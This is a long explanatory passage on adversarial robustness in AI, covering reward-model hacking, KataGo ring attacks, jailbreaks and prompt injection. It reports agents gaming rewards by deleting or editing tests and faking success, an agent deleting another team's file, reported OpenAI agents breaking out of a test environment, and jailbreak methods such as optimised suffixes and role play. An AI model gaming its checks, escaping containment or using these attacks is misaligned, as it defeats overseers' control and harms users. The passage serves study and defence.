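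Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, gave the search more freedom. A language model wrote each answer as a row of numbers, each standing for a piece of a word. Before the reward model saw the answer, a fixed rule swapped every number for another, which turned fluent sentences into nonsense. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to raise the score of the nonsense. The reward model, which ranked first on a public test, gave GPT-5's answers an average of 17.5 and the nonsense an average of 43.8. All 800 nonsense answers outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same request. Random strings averaged −3.4, so the reward model did not overrate everything unfamiliar. The search found the patterns that fooled it using only the scores, the same feedback that a policy gets in training.

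### Does ordinary training find the same errors?

Zhang and colleagues needed the swap because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy produces, and a language model that starts out fluent will almost never produce a page of nonsense. A reward model may therefore have severe errors that ordinary training never reaches.

Bukharin and colleagues tested how often ordinary training produces successful attacks on a reward model. They trained policies for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, then treated the policies' answers as attacks. By human judgement, these attacks succeeded against the three reward models only 20%, 24% and 18% of the time. Many of the answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. So Goodfellow's claim that maximising a reward puts a network under "exactly" the same conditions as an attack was too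 strong, at least for these policies.

Results were much worse for process reward models, which score each step of a solution. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) first attacked such models by using gradients to choose up to 100 word pieces to add to flawed solutions of competition mathematics problems. One small model's average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same additions raised its score for flawed solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. A larger model in the same family was only slightly affected. The attack failed completely on a third model, from the Qwen family, whose score fell.

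Next, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model (the policy) in the ordinary way, with the process reward model's score as its only reward. When they used the small reward model that had failed the gradient attack, the score climbed above 0.8 while the policy solved at most 3 to 4% of the problems. To see where the gain came from, they reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score on new problems had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, and rewording cut it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from style.

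The Qwen model withstood the gradient attack but did even worse in training. The score reached 1.0 within 100 steps while accuracy fell to zero, because the policy learned to answer every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The gradient attack could only add text to a solution that already contained a mistake, whereas the policy could leave the solution out. A reward model can therefore resist an attack under one set of limits and still fail under the limits of training.

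The experiment used a language model with only 1.5 billion weights and problems that it could hardly ever solve. The model could do little to get better at them, so the easiest way to raise its score was to write wrong answers that the reward model rated highly. A more capable model might have gotten more of its gains from correct answers.

### Cheating without a fooled network

The Qwen case is also hardly an error of the network. Its designers trained it to find the first wrong step in a solution, and a sentence with no mathematics has no wrong step. The mistake was using an error detector to measure success. Making the network more robust would not correct that, as with the cleaning robot that closes its eyes.

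Much reward hacking in current systems is of this kind. Developers often train coding agents on real bugs from public software and reward them by running tests on their repairs. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that agents have raised this reward by changing or deleting the tests, by writing code that handles only the inputs the tests use, and by making the program exit early and report success. Others search their copy of the project for the genuine repair. These methods work because the tests check less than the developer wanted, not because they fool a learned network.

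Measurements of how often this happens are recent. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) notes that an agent can pass some of the main benchmarks almost perfectly by hacking alone. It proposes planting known loopholes in tasks, so that a program can detect with certainty whether an agent has used one. In December 2026, the testing company Gray Swan published rates for 20 models on its own benchmark, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the agent cheated in 0.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest rate Faisal reports is 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

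These rates cover more than flaws in scoring. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The wide range between models suggests that developers can reduce such behaviour considerably, but it doesn't show whether the better models had more robust reward models, better tests or some other training. A low rate in 25 scenarios doesn't rule out serious cases. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) recalls that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

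### When the policy has a picture of its grader

In 2022, Gao and colleagues set aside the possibility that a capable policy might deliberately manipulate the reward model instead of drifting towards its errors by trial and error. They thought their models were too weak to do this, but warned that their curves might no longer hold once models were strong enough.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) looked for a step in that direction, a model that acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents claiming that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents claiming the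 reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

A version from late in the training run broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model much more sensitive to what it had learned the grader rewards. However, both versions were unfinished, and the rates come from an artificial conflict.

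Such a policy is more like an attacker than Gao's policies were, since it can work out what will score well without stumbling on it. But adversarial training, the remedy from image research, is poorly suited to such a policy. It punishes the errors that a search finds, and a policy that guesses its grader correctly makes no errors for the grader to punish. Højmark and colleagues point out that this policy behaves just like one with the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

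## Did systems become robust as they became more capable?

Reward models would be much less of a worry if networks became harder to fool as they improved. People in AI safety had often assumed this would happen, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (Gleave and McLean, 2023), an essay from the research non-profit FAR.AI.

It was reasonable to expect systems to become robust as they became more capable. Given time to look, people don't mistake a slightly noisy photo of a pig for an airliner, so one might expect a network that sees as well as a person to get it right too. Adversarial examples would then be a fault of mediocre networks and would disappear as networks improved. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, recalled a similar hope about language models. When Davies began testing them for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, people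 thought smarter models might understand a situation well enough that nobody could get harmful answers out of them.

Gleave and McLean accepted that greater capability often makes systems more robust. Image classifiers, for example, become more robust if they first train on a large general collection of pictures. Gleave and McLean also found it plausible that current systems offer only "a facsimile of intelligence" and that truly intelligent ones would lack these faults. This view is more comforting to people who think very powerful AI is decades away.

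### Why a checker has to be hard to fool

Most plans for aligning a powerful AI system rely on a second system to train or check it, such as a reward model or a program that searches it for hidden flaws. If the first system can exploit errors in the second, it may pass every check and still behave badly.

Gleave and McLean rated several plans by how able the main system would be to exploit its helper and how strongly its training would push it to do so. They rated training against a learned reward model as high risk, because the training raises the score the helper gives by any available means. They rated copying human demonstrations as low to medium risk, but this method can't take a system much beyond human ability. A helper that only inspects the finished system also seemed fairly safe, since its verdict isn't used in training. But a company is unlikely to discard a very expensive system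 after one failed inspection. It will probably adjust the training and inspect again, and after enough rounds a system may pass because the inspection missed its flaws.

They were less worried about a main system that has good aims but is vulnerable to attack. They counted robustness as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller tricks still worked. They gave a 20% chance that it would be solved before AI transforms the world, 45% that it would be solved afterwards, and 35% that it would never be solved. These are subjective guesses, and Gleave had recently helped develop the main evidence for pessimism, an attack on a Go-playing program.

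### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go programs seemed good candidates for systems that would be robust because they were capable. The best ones play far better than any person, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass. They also learn by playing against themselves, so throughout training they face an opponent that is trying to win.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo has a network that suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search that uses the network to look ahead. Search is measured in visits per move, roughly the number of positions examined. With a few thousand visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

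The attack worked like this:

1. An adversary with a randomly initialised network played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.
2. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required running the network on any position, but not seeing its weights, so the access was somewhere between white-box and black-box.
3. The adversary began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions, and then to more search, as it started to win.

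The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary tricked KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

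The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program and got a quite different adversary. It lures KataGo into building a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search. Against the original program, it won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits per move and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on expensive home hardware. Training it took 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

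Human amateurs beat the adversary, which is good evidence that it beat KataGo by exploiting a blind spot rather than by playing better Go. The positions are adversarial examples only in the broad sense, because the adversary finds them by search rather than by slightly altering anything.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it nine free stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used ring attacks to beat several other leading Go programs. The computer adversary was less successful against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

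KataGo far exceeded human skill but kept a weakness that ordinary players don't share, so skill alone doesn't guarantee robustness. One case is not enough to tell how common such weaknesses are, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. But they had chosen KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new version at 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

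Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one, they ran nine rounds of adversarial training, alternately training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and the adversary to beat the new KataGo. For the other, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up information from small neighbourhoods step by step, and its developer had suggested that this might be why KataGo misjudged large rings.

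All three defences failed against newly trained adversaries, though some attacks worked much better than others:

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from attack positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
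| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring, by an adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | The same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary that won 91% of its games used 6% as much computing power as its victim. The last adversary in the nine-round series used 26%, and the separate adversary used less than 5%.

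The vision transformer's failure made it unlikely that convolutional networks were the cause. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an Alignment Forum summary of the work, had earlier guessed that they were, and conceded that the guess looked wrong. Tseng and colleagues thought the most likely remaining cause was self-play. A program that only plays equally strong copies of itself has little reason to explore strange positions, and may never learn that it misjudges them.

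The defences helped. The nine-round program won nearly every game against each adversary it had trained against, and the 4% in the table shows that search protected it well against one new attack. But each defence worked much better against known attacks than against new ones. To a person, the rings look like slight variations on one trick, and a player can explain to a beginner how to avoid it. KataGo still hadn't learned the general rule after many thousands of examples.

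### Do larger language models resist better?

KataGo is a narrow system, and Gleave and McLean allowed that more general ones might do better. Language models come in many sizes, so researchers can measure whether robustness increases with size. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, including Gleave, 2024) compared models from two families, ranging from 7.6 million to about 14 billion weights. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as whether an e-mail is spam, because small models can do these nearly as well as large ones. The attacks added a short string of characters to the end of the text, and the most powerful used the model's gradient to choose the characters.

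Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. When models in the Pythia family judged film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to pick the longer of two words.

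*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) suggests one reason for the mixed results. It compares 21 language models on tasks they had to learn from examples in the prompt. Models that got fewer than 70% of the unaltered cases right had almost no robustness, whatever their size. Among the models that could do the task, those with more capacity tended to tolerate larger changes to the prompt. Capability seems to be necessary for robustness here, since a model that can barely do a task can't reliably keep its answer when the prompt changes.

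Howe and colleagues found that a few rounds of adversarial training cut the attack's success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones, and they resisted the attack better when the string was near the end of the text instead of right at the end. No model resisted it well when the string was at the beginning.

Further training can also undo earlier gains in robustness. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-weight model at successive stages of training. They used jailbreaks, inputs that make a language model do what its safety training was meant to prevent. After the model had learned to follow instructions, a set of ready-made jailbreak templates succeeded within ten tries on 50% of harmful requests. The figure rose to 67% after training on comparisons between answers, and to 90% after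 reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These last two stages, which normally make a model more useful, made this one easier to misuse.

### Does it help to think for longer?

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can adjust how long the models reason. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to fool. They did no adversarial training against the attacks, so any gain came from the extra reasoning. Zaremba had suggested the joint 2013 paper that introduced adversarial examples.

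In one set of experiments, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and wanted the model to answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. One attack filled the space with hundreds of examples of the attacker's chosen answer. Longer attacks worked better, but at any given length the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. When the target was seven times the right answer, success at first rose with more reasoning, because the model needed some reasoning to work out the answer the attacker wanted. Instructions hidden in web pages also stopped working in most settings as the model reasoned for longer.

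Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to succeed at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between each averaged around 16.

Longer reasoning didn't help much when the rules were vague. An automated attacker seeking help with something harmful often reworded the request as a general question on the same subject, and o1 answered it at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues argued that many of these answers didn't clearly break OpenAI's rules, so the problem was the rules themselves rather than how well the model applied them. Another attack made o1-mini easier to fool by getting it to reason less. Attackers who could bypass words and feed numbers of their choice directly into the network soon succeeded almost every time unless the researchers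 limited those numbers.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only when attackers couldn't access the intermediate reasoning. When they could, more reasoning made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already fairly robust, such as those trained adversarially, so it seems to supplement other defences more than replace them. Similarly, extra search made the ring attack on KataGo less reliable but didn't remove the weakness.

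### The models of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared leading models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with the success rate of attacks on them from a public competition. Capability explained about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies described the trend as positive but small, and attributed most of the improvement in safeguards to the money and effort companies had put into them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models by hiding instructions in material such as e-mails and documents. About 3% of the attempts worked, and capability again correlated only weakly with robustness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models, was also one of the most vulnerable.

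Newer results give more support to the old expectation that systems would become more robust as they became more capable. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests AI agents in an online shop that steers them away from the best purchase. With little reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 never made the best purchase, GPT-5.5 made it 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6-Sol 51.7%. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6-Sol reached 90.0%, while GPT-5.5 levelled off at about 50%. The models still did worse than on the same choices without the steering.

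Other comparisons show uneven improvement. *AgentPerturb* (2026) measures how much ten models' scores fall on two benchmarks when something disturbs their work. It found a weak tendency for more capable models to lose less. But two DeepSeek models one point apart on a general capability index differed more than tenfold in how much they lost on one benchmark, and the ten models' rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two kinds of automated attack succeeded 5.76% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1.

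Capability can also make a model harder to protect. AISI gives the example of an attacker and a model communicating in a code that a weaker monitoring model can't read. Gleave and McLean described the same problem, in which improving the main system but not its helper widens the gap between them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several of the properties that let one AI system monitor another are weakening.

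### Do attackers' costs grow faster than defenders'?

A system doesn't need to be impossible to fool if an attacker would have to spend more to fool it than they would gain. In 2023, Gleave and McLean proposed comparing how fast robustness and capability improve as systems grow. The gap between what systems can do and what they can safely do will widen if robustness improves more slowly than capability, and may close if it improves faster.

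Howe and colleagues made a similar comparison between attack and defence. Let D be the computing a defender spends on adversarial training, and A the computing an attacker then needs to succeed 2% of the time. On the spam task, their results roughly follow

A = k · Dˢ,

where k and s are constants for a model of a given size. If s were 1, doubling the defender's spending would double the attacker's costs. In their measurements s was below 1 at every size. Suppose it were 0.5. A defender who spent 1,024 times as much on training would raise the attacker's costs only 32-fold.

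The comparison is somewhat better for the defender than it sounds, because the defender trains the model once, while this attacker has to search again for every message. The constant k also grew with the size of the model. Howe and colleagues concluded that if this growth continued, very large models with adversarial training could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. They were extrapolating from fairly small models on simple tasks, and s was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

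Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the attacker's effort more directly, by counting the arithmetic operations needed to jailbreak a model on half of a set of harmful requests. A gradient-based attack needed 20 times as many operations against a model with 7 billion weights as against one with 0.5 billion. But each step of that attack runs the model many times, and a model with 14 times as many weights takes about 14 times as much computing to run. Most of the increase therefore came from the computing needed to run a larger model, which its owner needs too, and not from greater resistance. Attacks using ready-made templates needed only 2.8 times as many operations, and they still worked on 94% of the requests after ten tries.

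Attackers also benefit from better AI. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings for *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025). More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A new model may therefore be fairly safe from attacks by older models until equally capable models become widely available. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that jailbreaking a model used to make it noticeably less competent, but that this loss shrinks as models become more capable, which also helps attackers.

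Companies that invest heavily in defence have made their systems much harder to break. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many requests about biological weapons and similar misuse of biology in one leading system, and more than 7 hours in another released six months later. They have still broken every system they tested, and Davies said that their own methods improve each time the defences do. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. All four were among the most capable models of their time, so the difference probably comes mainly from how much their developers invested in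 safeguards.

Attacks have therefore become harder, but mostly where someone worked to make them harder, and there is no good evidence yet that the effort needed to attack normally grows faster than the effort needed to defend. The Go experiments show how each side can have an advantage. During the nine rounds of adversarial training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as teaching KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues had to do both, because KataGo could learn to resist an attack only after they had found it. The separate adversary, trained afterwards with under 5% of the computing used for KataGo, needed to find only one attack that they had missed.

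## How much do jailbreaks share with adversarial examples?

Researchers disagree about whether a jailbreak is an adversarial example. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call jailbreaks instances of "the exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that people had studied for a decade. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, draw an important distinction between the two because an adversarial example makes a model err, while a jailbreak gets it to use an ability it has.

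Between 2017 and 2023, researchers took methods of searching for inputs that fool image classifiers and adapted them to text, in steps that are easy to trace. But most early jailbreaks came from people trying prompts in a chatbot to see what would happen.

### From pixels to words

An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph slightly without anyone noticing, but words can't be changed by small amounts in the same way. Swapping even one word may reverse the meaning of a sentence, in which case the model should change its answer.

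Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, got around this by leaving the original text alone and adding a sentence to it. They attacked systems that answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph by picking out the words that contain the answer. If p is the paragraph, q the question and a the correct answer, the adversary looks for

min over s of F1( f(p + s, q), a ), where s must not contradict a.

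Here f is the system, p + s is the paragraph with the sentence s added at the end, and F1 is a score that gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the right one. Suppose the paragraph says that Tesla left for Prague in 1880, and the question asks which city Tesla moved to that year. An extra sentence about Tadakatsu moving to Chicago in 1881 doesn't change the correct answer. But it shares many words with the question, so a system may answer "Chicago".

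Sentences like this, which a program drafted and paid workers corrected, lowered the average score of sixteen published systems from 75% to 36%. In another version, the adversary could add any ten words, grammatical or not, choosing them by trial and error using the system's probabilities. The average score of the four systems tested fell to 7%. When the added sentence was picked at random from the approved set, people's score fell from 92.6% to 89.2%, while the score of the same four systems fell from about 76% to 43%.

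Jia and Liang noted that the reading systems treated sentences with different meanings as the same, which is the reverse of the mistake image networks make when they treat pictures with the same meaning as different.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use the gradient on text. Their target was a classifier that reads a text one character at a time and represents each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the place for that character. Nobody can type half an "a", but the network's arithmetic works perfectly well on fractions, so backpropagation gives a slope for every entry in the row. Replacing the character a with b lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the loss changes by roughly

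g_b − g_a,

where g_a and g_b are the slopes for the two characters at that place in the text. One gradient computation therefore ranks every possible swap at every position. Without it, the attacker would have to run the classifier once per swap. The ranking is only approximate, because a slope describes small steps and a swap is a large one.

The attack fooled a classifier that sorted news articles into four topics. Changing at most 10% of an article's characters was enough to produce a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the articles. People sorted the altered articles almost as accurately as the originals (85.7% against 87.5%), since the changes looked like typing errors.

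Ebrahimi and colleagues then tried swapping whole words in film reviews, with strict rules to keep the meaning the same. These rules left them with only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had got right.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, no longer tried to disguise the change. They looked for one short run of words that would cause the same error whatever text it was attached to:

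min over t of E[ L(θ, t + x, k) ], averaged over many texts x,

where t is the trigger, t + x is the text with the trigger in front, and k is the label the attacker wants. The search used slopes in much the same way as HotFlip. Three added words cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Any of five single words cut accuracy on the pairs where it does follow from about 90% to under 2%. This held for three models, one of which had played no part in the search.

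Many of the words that worked on the sentence pairs matched known biases in the training data, so the models had learned patterns that did predict the label in that data. Ilyas's group had made a similar claim about images a few months earlier.

One of Wallace's experiments looks much more like a jailbreak because the attack searched for output that people don't want. Its target was GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text it receives instead of assigning a label. The search raised the probability of about thirty racist sentences, and the trigger it found made GPT-2 produce racist text after unrelated input. The trigger also worked on a version of GPT-2 three times as large.

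### Are aligned models adversarially aligned?

By 2023, developers were training chatbots to refuse harmful requests. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested whether that training would hold against this kind of search. They first tried two existing attacks on text. Each attack could add 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and succeeded if the model produced a chosen toxic phrase. The stronger attack worked 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on LLaMA, which had no safety training, and only 8% on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA tuned to avoid harmful output.

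The attacks on Vicuna might have failed because it was robust or because they were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test cases known to have a solution. They ran GPT-2 on up to a million short sequences of tokens, picked an output that almost never appeared, and tested whether each attack could find an input that produced it. The stronger attack solved 11% of the cases, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. The other attack never reached 10%. Because the attacks often failed even when a solution existed, their failure on Vicuna was little evidence that it was robust. Defenders of image classifiers had earlier mistaken failed attacks for proof of robustness.

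Attacks through images gave a much clearer result. Some language models also accept pictures, which a second network turns into rows of numbers like those that represent words. An attacker can follow the gradient from the model's answer back to the pixels, without the jumps between words that hinder attacks on text. Carlini and colleagues ran ordinary projected gradient descent on four small open models of this kind, and all four produced the chosen toxic text 100% of the time.

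Jailbreaks that use images come most directly from the 2013 finding, because the attack, the type of input and the reason it works are the same, and only the goal is different. Carlini and colleagues set no real limit on the size of the change and started from random noise, so there was no original picture to preserve. Their images are closer to the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues than to a slightly altered photo of a pig. The changes turned out small anyway, which Carlini and colleagues reported just to show how easy the attack was.

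They conjectured that a better search would break text-only models too. A month later Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published one. Carlini and Nasr were among the authors. The attacker leaves the harmful request x as it is and adds a run of tokens s after it:

min over s of −log P( t | x + s ),

where t is an opening that agrees to the request and P is the probability the model gives it. The attacker specifies only the opening because a model that has begun to comply usually carries on. To get one suffix that works widely, Zou and colleagues added up this loss over 25 requests and several models.

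With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, too many to test them all. Zou and colleagues used gradients to shortlist token swaps, tested a sample of them directly, and kept the best. They described this method as a small variation on earlier ones. A single suffix made Vicuna attempt 98% of 100 harmful requests that had not been used in the search. For Llama 2, which had more safety training, the figure was 84%, compared with 35% for the best earlier method.

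They then sent suffixes made for open models to commercial chatbots whose internals they could not access. The table gives the percentage of 388 harmful requests that each chatbot attempted to fulfil. The last column counts a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked.

| Model | Request alone | With suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 47.9 |
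| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 66.0 |

Transfer, one of the strangest properties of adversarial images, also appeared in text. This may be partly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, since adversarial images also transfer better between a network and others trained to imitate it. The attack's near-failure on Claude 2 fits that explanation, though Zou and colleagues suspected that Claude's chat interface also had a filter in front of the model.

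Some of the suffixes were partly readable, with fragments that seemed to be requests for roughly what the attacker wanted, whereas the patterns in adversarial images usually mean nothing to a person. Searching for longer helped only up to a point, after which the suffixes fitted the open models better but transferred less well.

Zou and colleagues guessed that nobody had tried this simple method earlier because people were still thinking about text classifiers. An attack on a classifier has to leave the true label unchanged, and an error caused by adding a string of nonsense doesn't count as a success. A chatbot should refuse to explain how to do something terrible no matter what text is added to the request, so a nonsense string that gets it to comply is a successful attack.

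### Jailbreaks written by hand

The jailbreaks that made the word famous came before the automated attacks. People had been sharing them on social media since ChatGPT's release. They wrote them in ordinary language, often as role play, and needed no gradients or access to the model's weights. On GPT-3.5, one of Zou's group spent at most 30 seconds rewording by hand each request that the automated suffixes had failed on, and got nearly all of them through.

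Wei and colleagues offered an explanation for these handwritten attacks that has little to do with pixels or slopes. They proposed two causes.

- **Competing objectives.** A developer trains a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe. An attacker can set up a request so that refusing would mean breaking a harmless-looking instruction or writing something very improbable. The model then has to give up one of its goals, and sometimes gives up safety.
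- **Mismatched generalisation.** A model learns its abilities from a huge and varied collection of text, but its safety training covers far fewer kinds of input. An attacker who puts a request in an unusual form may find that the model still understands it but no longer refuses.

They tested the idea by using it to design attacks. Their main test set was 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming work, which the safety training had presumably covered. Without any attack, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude v1.3 none. The best single attack, a combination of simple ones, worked on 94% of the requests for GPT-4 and 81% for Claude. For every request, at least one of the 28 attacks they tried worked on each model. On 317 further requests that they hadn't looked at while designing the attacks, at least one of the best three attacks worked on 96% for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

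They also tested whether the details of an attack mattered. One attack, a set of rules for the answer, worked on a quarter of the requests to GPT-4. When they reversed the rules, it worked on none.

Two other results count against the hope that larger models would outgrow the problem. GPT-4's greater capability made it vulnerable to requests written in a code, which it could read and often answered. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read them, so the attack failed. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it on them, but other kinds of attack still worked. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

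Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanation only indirectly, because they could not look inside GPT-4 or Claude. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described their explanation as a prominent hypothesis about a problem that researchers did not understand well enough. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence for the part of the explanation about generalisation, from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

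If Wei's account is right, jailbreaks and adversarial examples have quite different causes. An ordinary image network misclassifies pictures that are close to its training examples and almost identical to ones it gets right. A handwritten jailbreak usually gives the model an input far from those in its safety training. The image network also fails to recognise what is in the picture, as when it labels a pig an airliner, whereas a jailbroken chatbot has usually understood the request.

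Jailbreaks look more like adversarial examples if we treat the decision to refuse as a classifier inside the model that sorts requests into acceptable and unacceptable. A successful jailbreak is then an ordinary misclassification. There is some evidence for this view, since researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity that signal unwanted behaviour. The view fits Zou's attack better than Wei's examples, because a suffix of near-gibberish gives the model no good reason to comply.

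### What the image game had and the chatbot game lacks

The differences matter most to anyone building or checking a defence. The table compares three cases. The last is an attack on an AI system through something it reads for its user.

| | Altered photograph | Jailbreak | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | An outsider | The user | An outsider |
| What the attacker may change | Every pixel, slightly | Everything the user types | A page, file or message |
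| What counts as failure | A wrong label | An answer that breaks the developer's rules | An action the user didn't ask for |
| Best attacks as of 2025 | Gradient search | People, or programs that rewrite text | People, or programs that rewrite text |

Searching for an attack is slow in text because text is discrete. Zou's method runs the model about 256,000 times to choose 20 tokens, while Carlini's image attack needed at most 500 steps. After the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini agreed, in answer to a question from Adam Gleave, that this might help defenders. An image can have a million continuous inputs, while a text has perhaps a thousand words, each from a list of about a hundred thousand tokens. But nobody could quickly check a defence that relied on the slow search.

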